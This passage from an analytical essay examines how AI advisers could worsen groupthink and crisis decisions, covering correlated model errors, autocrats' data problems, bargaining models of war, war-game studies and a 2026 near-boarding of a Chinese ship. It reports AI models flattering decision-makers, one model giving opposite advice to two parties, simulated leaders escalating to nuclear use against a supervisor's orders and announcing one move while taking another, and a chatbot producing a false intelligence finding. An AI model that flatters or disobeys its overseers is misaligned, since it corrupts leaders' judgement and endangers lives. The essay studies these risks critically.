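The comparison supported Janis's classification of all seven cases and also classified Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. It found no groupthink in the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, so a careful group can still approve a plan that fails.

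Tetlock and colleagues found less support for Janis's claims about causes. Faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted its drive for agreement, but cohesion and a stressful situation did not. The test also relied on writers who knew how each decision had turned out, which may have biased their accounts of the meetings.

The rest of the evidence is thinner than the theory's fame suggests. Esser counts hundreds of publications that cite groupthink but only tens that test it, and an earlier review found that most of the tests partly supported it. One of the better results comes from a study of 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973, which found that the more procedural defects an American president's group had shown, the worse the outcome was for American interests and the sharper the conflict was afterwards. This supports the claim that bad procedure leads to bad decisions,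 but not that friendship causes bad procedure.

Roderick Kramer (1998), who studies organisations, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis did not have. He concluded that Janis had overstated the group's influence, and that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences, wanting above all to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. If Kramer is right, a better-run meeting might have changed little, because the advisers' doubts about military success did not address what the president feared most.

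Kramer's account and Tetlock's are compatible, since a president who has already chosen on political grounds is likely to run a poor meeting. In both accounts, how much the group's members like each other matters less than Janis thought. This is relevant to AI because a chatbot changes which ministers have formed an opinion before the meeting, and from what material, without making them like each other more.

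### How AI enters a group

A leader who has talked a plan through with a chatbot the night before a meeting may arrive already convinced. Agreeable answers tend to make people more certain, which makes it harder to follow Janis's advice to hold back one's preference. The leader's colleagues also cannot rebut the chatbot's arguments because they did not hear them, whereas everyone in the cabinet room in 1961 at least heard the CIA make its case.

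*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, lists seven ways AI could weaken institutions. One is private, flattering exchanges that harden a user's views. Another is reliance on similar models, which narrows the range of ideas people express. The draft is mostly about citizens, but the two effects could combine in a government if a leader's private chats harden one view and staff who rely on similar models offer fewer alternatives.

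A whole organisation can easily end up using the same model. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil offered only Gemini at first, so officers in rival branches who would once have started from their own notes could start from much the same draft.

A leader who does not know that aides consulted the same chatbot will count one opinion several times. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, one "yes" from it justifies raising confidence in a plan from 50% to 80%. If two aides then recommend the plan after asking the same chatbot, and the leader treats them as separate advisers who are each right 80% of the time, the leader's confidence rises to 94% after the first aide and 98% after the second, although the evidence still justifies only 80%.

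Members who start with the same mistake may also trust each other more. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) measured each group's shared error, which is how far its members' first estimates were, on average, from what the evidence supported. Groups with a larger shared error earned less and made worse predictions in all three versions of the experiment. Shared error also led members to give more weight to what their peers thought, while a member's own initial error did not. A common briefing from one AI model could also produce a shared error, although the one in the experiment did not come from an AI.

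### What agreement among five advisers is worth

If five advisers judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of the five advisers are right. If all five repeat the answer of one model that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, so four of the advisers add nothing to its accuracy.

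Most real staffs fall between these extremes. In the table, the advisers repeat the model on some questions and judge the rest independently.

| Questions on which all five repeat the model | Majority is right | All five agree | Chance they are right when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| One in ten | 82% | 25% | 87% |
| Half | 77% | 59% | 74% |
| All | 70% | 100% | 70% |

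Occasional copying of an AI model's answers by advisers hardly affects how often the majority is right, but it makes unanimous advice much less reliable. When advisers repeat the model's answer on only one question in ten, the chance that a unanimous group is wrong rises from about 1% to 13%. Unanimous advice suffers the most damage, but leaders are least likely to notice it there because they are likely to feel safest when nobody objects.

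Leaders can also use the table as a rough test of whether their advisers are independent. Independent advisers of this quality would all agree only about one time in six, so a staff that nearly always agrees on hard questions is probably not independent. AI need not be the cause, since the advisers may have read the same report or heard what the leader wants.

If all the advisers copy their analysis from one model, there may also be no unspoken doubts or written objections for a good chairman to draw out. McCauley thought that some of Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers had agreed in public without being persuaded. Schlesinger had written his objections down, so Kennedy needed only to ask for them.

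### Do different models make different mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to give the advisers models from different companies. It helps less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Pairs from the same company matched more often, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points after controlling for other features. More accurate models shared more errors, so leaders who buy the most accurate models may also get the least variety.

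Voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

The danger is greatest on hard questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight AI answers to a question agreed 29% of the time on a very difficult medical test, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. In a separate check on an easier test, telling the models to argue the other side overturned none of the 746 agreed answers. Showing them documents with contrary evidence worked better, overturning 14 to 26.5% of the wrong agreements across three tests and 3.3 to 5.5% of the correct ones.

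Leaders' questions are more often forecasts than exam questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n advisers are equally accurate and r is the correlation between their errors, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

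n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five models with a correlation (r) of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent advisers, and adding more models would never raise that above 1.3. Five people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent advisers.

That comparison is probably too harsh on the models. When something surprising happens, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even those who reasoned well and independently. Spiro's human range also comes from other studies, which used different questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excessive agreement depends on what one expects from independent models. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other.

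The objection weakens the 0.77 figure more than it weakens the practical worry. A leader wants to know whether a second model will catch the first one's mistake, regardless of whether they fail together because of similar training or because the question is hard. Spiro's three models also all overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and surprise does not easily explain that shared bias. Averaging their estimates would not remove it.

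There is evidence that the right mixture of models helps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across models can identify correct answers well, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied AI models that grade other models' answers, found that graders from different companies were about as correlated as graders from the same company. Combining leading commercial models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority verdicts. A staff should therefore test which models make different mistakes instead of assuming that models from different suppliers will.

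In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, saying it wanted to avoid depending on one vendor, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Having several vendors protects the Pentagon's bargaining position, but it does not ensure that officers who consult different products get independent advice, and several of the eight companies mainly sell chips or cloud computing.

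People do not yet seem to have picked up the models' errors, at least on the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro tracked 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but only as much as one would expect from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, and less than a hurried aide would have.

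Human advisers can share an error even without AI, as Israel's intelligence officers did in 1973. But people have different careers and sources, and a leader can preserve some of that variety with little effort by having each adviser write down a judgement before consulting a model. Each brief could also name the model its author used, so that the leader can count five briefs from one model as a single opinion.

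### Autocrats and their own assumptions

A prime minister whose cabinet and chatbots all agree with him or her may still hear objections from the opposition, the press and the voters, but an autocrat has silenced most of these. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make this isolation worse. The ruler's ideology influences which data the state collects, which goals it sets for its AI systems and how officials interpret the results. The output then reflects the ruler's assumptions but looks like independent confirmation of them.

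They wrote before ChatGPT's release and were thinking of systems that monitor and predict what citizens do, so applying their argument to chatbot flattery extends it. They were answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks AI could turn central control of information from a dictatorship's weakness into its decisive advantage. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, calls his own side's case a set of "plausibility claims" and points to better evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang.

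Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a real company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. Citizens who censor themselves reveal little of what they think, so a system trained on their posts was poor at recognising dissent. Adding more such posts barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved accuracy significantly. The study supports Farrell and colleagues' view that censored data does harm, but it also shows that a regime can repair some of the damage with data from freer countries.

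Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. By calibration they mean setting the threshold at which a surveillance system labels someone a risk, not matching confidence to accuracy. Suppose a system that is right 99% of the time scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Raising the threshold means flagging far fewer innocent people but missing some of the ten threats. A better model reduces both kinds of error, but the ruler still has to trade one against the other.

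This dilemma concerns repression more than advice, but part of the argument applies to both. Lower officials report the numbers they know will please the central government. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to protest. Anyone in Beijing who treated the codes as health data would have wrongly concluded that the depositors were infected. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that such data looks more authoritative after an AI system has processed it.

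Bad information and repression can also reinforce each other. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model of dictatorships in which repression lowers the immediate threat to the ruler but raises the stakes of losing power. In such regimes, even subordinates who know better have no chance to stop a disastrous decision.

### China's army and its commanders

In June 2026, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to military operations, according to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The newspaper blamed training methods and human feedback. It warned that models could endorse obvious errors, distort assessments to support a choice the commander had already made, and ignore alternatives. It expected the danger to grow as the army used generative AI for command,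 intelligence and wargames.

*PLA Daily* publishes nothing without official approval, so the article is good evidence that the army's leadership allows people to voice concern about the subject publicly. It is not evidence that a flattering model has misled any Chinese commander.

As reported, the warning treats sycophancy as a fault in the software. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) sees a greater danger in the officers whose reports the software reads. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed five of the six men he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. The sixth spent his career enforcing discipline and has never commanded troops in the field. Other researchers, who studied thousands of the army's procurement requests, think the leadership may want AI to make up for officers it considers weak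 and inexperienced.

Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. That increase is less striking given that articles linking AI with command roughly tripled over the same period, but the newspaper has kept stating the principle as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

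Lim's central argument is that purges make it dangerous to report bad news, so officers exaggerate their units' readiness. Software that helps commanders decide uses those reports, along with supply and personnel records, and repeats the exaggeration in a form that looks precise. Systems that work from sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed. By Lim's argument, the problem is therefore worst in the tools meant to replace experienced judgement.

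*PLA Daily* discusses both parts of this problem. It has published about 340 articles on AI and data quality, and it mentioned fabricated data 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. Lim found no article that connects fear of the purges with the data that military AI depends on. Whether officers have missed the connection or think it unwise to publish, the army cannot openly discuss a remedy.

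Lim's counts come from keyword searches, so they measure what a newspaper prints rather than what officers believe or what the army's software does. There is better evidence that false reporting occurs. At the end of 2025 the commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results, which strongly suggests that the problem is real. No outsider has shown that such reports have corrupted a particular AI system. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* goes further and suggests that filtered intelligence could make China overconfident about a war over Taiwan, but it offers no evidence from inside the planning.

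### A machine with nothing to fear

One counterargument is that AI might improve on human advice more for a ruler surrounded by frightened people than for a democratic leader, because the ruler's advisers are less honest to begin with. An official who tells a dictator that the army is not ready may lose his post or his freedom, a risk that a chatbot does not face.

The reply first requires information from sources other than frightened people. Suppose half of an army's units are ready for war. All commanders of ready units report that their units are ready, and so do 19 in 20 commanders of unready units. A unit reported ready then has only a 51% chance of being ready. An honest model that knew how often commanders lie would tell the ruler this, but a model with only the reports could not work it out. Satellite images or unannounced inspections of even a hundred units would expose lying on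 this scale. Yang's result with Twitter posts suggests that foreign and uncensored sources could similarly help a model gauge public opinion.

The model's developers would also have to be safe from reprisal, because they have careers to protect and they decide which answers to reward. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, China requires providers of generative AI to control content and to have people review politically sensitive functions. An engineer choosing between a model that criticises the leader's policy and one that praises it faces the same incentives as any other subordinate.

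A ruler could try to escape these rules by keeping an uncensored model for private use. Authoritarian governments already do something like this with opinion polls that only officials may read. But a foreign model might leak the ruler's questions to a rival state, and a domestic one needs developers who dare to build it. A ruler who came to trust only the machine would also be an easy target for an AI with a goal of its own.

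Finally, the ruler would have to ask without revealing the hoped-for answer, and then believe a reply that every official contradicts. The officials' agreement would be very weak evidence, but the ruler would still find it persuasive and might well conclude that the AI was faulty. The engineers called in to repair it would also have strong reasons to agree with the ruler.

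## How bad advice could turn a crisis into a war

A ruler who wrongly believes that his army is ready may still avoid a war. Fighting harms both sides, so they can usually find a settlement they both prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why governments sometimes fail to reach one, and its explanation helps show where bad advice could do the most damage.

### How optimism can rule out a deal

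Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory they could divide. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each state (0.5 − 0.1), so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. In general, a peaceful division exists if:

(A's believed chance of winning − A's cost) + (B's believed chance of winning − B's cost) ≤ 1

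If advisers raise the two beliefs to 65% and 60%, A will insist on at least 0.55 and B on at least 0.50. Together they demand 1.05, which is more than there is to share.

| A's believed chance of winning | B's believed chance of winning | Cost to each | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
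| 65% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | None |
| 75% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.40 | None |
| 65% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The fourth row shows that one badly misled leader is enough to rule out a deal. A leader who doesn't know that half of an adviser's answers just repeat the leader's own view can easily be 20 points too confident, which would eliminate all the room for a deal in the first row.

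If the two sides' losses from war would add up to more than 1, the full value of what is in dispute, some deal is better for both than fighting, even when each is certain it would win. Losses in an all-out nuclear war would surely be that high. Overconfidence about winning is therefore most dangerous when the war would be conventional, or when leaders are also assured that a nuclear war would stay limited.

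The same chatbot could make both leaders optimistic. Fearon assumes that rational people with the same information reach the same estimate, but a sycophantic model may give each side the estimate it hopes for. In AlgorithmWatch's email test, one model gave two party offices opposite advice on the same policy.

### What the model leaves out

Optimism does not fully explain war between rational states. As Fearon points out, rational leaders know that there is only one true probability of victory, so if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%, at least one must be wrong. They could share what they know, but each side has military secrets and a reason to exaggerate its strength.

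A leader can also learn from the rival's willingness to fight. Suppose A's leader puts A's chance of winning at 65%, and rivals who would win a war stand firm twice as often as rivals who would lose it. Seeing B stand firm should then lower A's estimate to 48%, which makes a deal possible again even if B still puts its own chance of winning at 60%.

The political scientists Fey and Ramsay extended this reasoning to prove that, in a certain class of models, rational states never go to war out of mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, defend the older view that mutual optimism can cause war. They object that the proof assumes either side can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight, which real states cannot do.

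This dispute is about rational leaders, but bad advice can stop a leader from learning as a rational one would. If a chatbot tells A that B's firmness is a bluff, A's estimate stays at 65%. Fearon notes that the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who popularised the link between optimism and war, partly blamed leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men.

Other wars have causes that accurate advice would not remove. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot credibly promise restraint once it is stronger. The model also treats each state as a single person, but a leader who would escape the suffering may give less weight to the losses from war than the public does.

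### Three routes from bad advice to war

The table covers only inflated chances of victory. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recalls the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians. The oracle replied that he would destroy a great empire, and he did, but the empire was his own. The paper warns that no AI system can remove the uncertainty of war, and it quotes a Russian statement expressing the hope that AI will do so. According to the statement, AI will also change how states perceive the costs and benefits of fighting, which are the quantities in Fearon's model.

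A leader can also judge the military odds correctly but misread the adversary. In the earlier case with even odds and costs of 0.1, B will fight rather than accept less than 0.4. If an adviser wrongly says that war would cost B 0.3, A's leader will think B would settle for 0.2 and may demand the other 0.8. If A does, B will choose war, even though both sides agree on the odds. Zatsepina (2026) sees a similar danger when nuclear powers understand deterrence differently and AI makes their decisions faster and more opaque.

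The third route is false certainty under a short deadline. Suppose an adviser is 95% sure that a rival is about to attack, but the evidence supports only 80%. The leader will strike first if the probability is above 90%. With another day, the leader could consult an independent source that is right 80% of the time. If that source saw no attack coming, even the inflated 95% would fall to 83%, and the leader would hold back. A short deadline leaves no time to make that check or to see what the rival does next.

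### Simulations in which models decide

Most crisis simulations have put the model in the leader's place. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early one, in which copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The copies chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each of five models played ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack.

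All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in all three scenarios, though in only 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without RLHF or other safety training chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions. The training that can make a model agreeable seems to have made it less warlike too, although the version without it was also worse at following instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results for 12 later models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

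*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found much more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic strike. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. A model chose it once, and random accidents built into the game caused the other two. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

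In some of these games, a model misread its adversary. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini.

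GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that much of the escalation by AI models in war games comes from the games' rules. The two analysts, who work at a US national laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The models avoided war at first, and again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

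League and Dawson played each version only a few times. They also let their players write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they do not know which difference mattered. But their suspicion is worrying for advice to leaders, because a president who consults a chatbot in a crisis will probably tell it what outcome the government wants.

### Simulations in which models advise

A model's choices as a simulated leader are weak evidence of the advice it would give, since it might act aggressively in a game but advise a real president cautiously. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to an adviser's job. Working in 48 teams, 214 national security experts considered a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team recommended a response to the president. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated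 whole teams, in 80 games for each set-up.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did, and GPT-3.5 matched the experts on more than half. The results were mixed, though people often cite the study as proof that models are more aggressive than experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use an AI weapon for targeting.

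The study also showed that a leader's stated goals can change the advice. The president's orders were to protect American lives, then the ships, and to avoid escalation. Adding these orders to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and made the other two models less likely to recommend holding fire. This may be obedience rather than flattery, because avoiding escalation came last on the list. The models also invented debates between team members, who stayed in "farcical harmony" even when the instructions described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A leader who asked such a model to imagine a cabinet debate would learn little about real disagreement.

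Benchmarks test advice on a larger scale by asking models to pick from fixed options. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models often recommended less escalation when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain.

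The same two organisations then tested newer models on nuclear policy. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 escalation scenarios and asked eight models to advise each of the nine nuclear-armed states, repeating every question five times. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

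The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An aide who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking again. No human experts answered the questions, so it is unclear whether 8 to 23% is high or whether experts would have been more consistent.

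*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), by contrast, found that some models recommended a nuclear launch almost every time. Touchent cast nine models as advisers in a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The prompt did not mention civilians and described the leadership as expecting to win. When their side was already winning, GPT-5.2 still recommended a launch in all 30 English runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. In Japanese, Sonnet's rate was zero.

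GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Simulation | GPT-5.2's role | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | 17% of games (tactical weapons) |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader | 100% of games (tactical weapons) |
| 2026 nuclear benchmark | Adviser choosing among five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser told to win a board game | 100% of runs |

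The figures measure different things, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. A single escalation rate is a poor guide to what a model would tell a president, because the answer depends so much on the role, the goal and the time limit. None of these studies kept a crisis the same and changed only the leader's preferred option, so they provide little direct evidence on flattery.

### Simulations with human decision-makers

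People in military simulations have tended to distrust AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes a tabletop exercise on nuclear command in which players discounted information from AI tools and trusted human sources more.

"Black Box Warfare", a later and much larger study, had a similar result (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Its 2,015 participants, all Israeli military personnel, used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They were strongly averse to the system's advice, especially when an attack could cause many civilian casualties or other collateral damage. Explaining the system's reasoning reduced this aversion.

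That last result makes the study less reassuring about chatbots, because they explain their answers by default. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Choosing a target is also a narrower task than deciding whether to start a war, and the players in the 2023 exercise had far less experience with chatbots than leaders have now.

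AI could also affect a crisis by making each side more afraid of the other's machines. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised games from early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. How much AI the rival used had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But none of these exercises tested what happens when a player's own adviser knows which option the player prefers and argues for it.

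### A model built for the president

Some lawyers expect the White House to have its own AI adviser. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) proposes a central system that the president would question directly, supported by separate AI agents that draw on classified and public data. Each agent could cover a department, such as State or Defense, or a task, such as briefings, legal analysis or arguing against a plan.

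DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that executives and federal employees already use AI and that the president will feel pressure to keep up. This is a good reason to expect a president to use AI to some extent, but it doesn't show that a president needs one central adviser. He mentions sycophancy only briefly, as a risk that could create "a dangerous echo chamber at the highest level of government".

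The separate agents would offer some protection, because a fact that the briefing agent invented about an adversary might never reach the others. But agents built on the same underlying model would probably share many of its errors, and the central system could drop their caveats when it combined their answers. The system's developers would also have an incentive to please their only customer.

DiNapoli imagines President Kennedy consulting such a system during the Cuban missile crisis. He notes that the CIA had vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, and an AI relying on the agency's reports would probably have repeated the mistake.

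The proposal would be riskier if the government also used "TrumpGPT", a hypothetical system described by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. It would learn the president's opinions and help officials throughout the government follow them. If officials used it to write their reports, the president's adviser would read reports already fitted to the president's views and could mistake them for independent support.

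Few laws would constrain the system, because most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency rules that do not bind the president. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could make funding conditional on keeping the system's prompts, answers and logs. This seems the most useful safeguard in the proposal, because a complete record would let investigators check whether the advice followed the president's wishes and how often its predictions came true.

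### How good advice could slow escalation

In the bargaining model, accurate AI advisers could also make war less likely. Fearon notes that analysts with the same information can disagree about how a war would go because war is so complex. An accurate adviser on each side could bring the two governments' estimates closer together and make a deal possible again. But neither adviser would have access to the other side's secrets, and a government that expected to lose might still bluff.

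Better advice could also add options. On a small sample of questions from the 2026 nuclear benchmark, models could answer "none of the above" and propose something else. They did so in 40 of 136 answers, mostly by combining the listed options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 proposals had a nuclear element. All 14 arms control proposals suggested conditional cooperation, which was not among the original options. A leader who asks an open question may therefore hear about compromises that a fixed list of options would leave out.

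Models can sometimes recognise a spiral of fear as well. In one of Payne's games, Claude noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. In another, it identified the same kind of danger but escalated on the grounds that backing down would look weak. A human leader could have accepted the warning and rejected the recommendation to escalate, which is an advantage of using a model to advise rather than decide.

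Whether AI slows a crisis also depends on how leaders use the time it saves. They could spend it checking sources and waiting for the rival's reply. But armed forces want AI partly for "decision advantage", which means making better decisions faster than the enemy can counter them. If both sides act sooner instead, each will have less time to discover that its adviser was wrong.

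## AI advice in the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military used AI heavily from the first day. A chatbot's mistake later nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Critics have also blamed AI for a missile strike on an Iranian school and suggested that flattering chatbots encouraged the decision to go to war. The evidence that AI was at fault is fairly good for the ship incident, mixed for the school strike and almost absent for the decision to go to war.

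### The false report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026 US forces prepared to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account in detail:

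1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report.
4. The analyst circulated the report, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.
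5. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

The formatting may have done as much harm as the mistake. Commanders are used to trusting documents in that format because it normally means a trained person has weighed the evidence. Here it made one chatbot answer look more reliable without adding any evidence about the cargo.

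How far to trust such an answer depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear parts, and that a chatbot flags every such cargo but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. There will be about ten false alarms for each true one, so an alarm has only a 9% chance of being right. If the analyst already had grounds to put the chance at one in 20, the same alarm would raise it to 84%. Commanders needed to know which of these starting odds applied, but officials apparently learned of the chatbot's role only in the final check, so nobody could have made this calculation earlier.

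An independent check helps a lot in the first situation. If a second source that is right 90% of the time also finds nuclear parts, the chance rises from 9% to 47%. If it finds none, the chance falls to about 1%.

### Anonymous sources and a guarded official response

Everything known about the ship incident comes from CNN's unnamed sources. In the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

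CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not say where the ship was headed.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. One of its officials told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). On the day CNN published the story, Trump announced that he was barring CNN and two other outlets from the White House over what he called fake news. He did not say whether this story was a reason.

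Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to let inspectors general investigate the ship incident and the school strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. The senators' letter cites press reports, so it does not corroborate CNN's account. No inspector general appears to have published findings.

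The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. Boarding the ship would have been a serious act against a nuclear power, but war would also have required China to respond with force and both governments to keep escalating. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicted a major diplomatic incident, which seems more likely.

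### Why the check came so late

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they select targets. CNN also found that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models.

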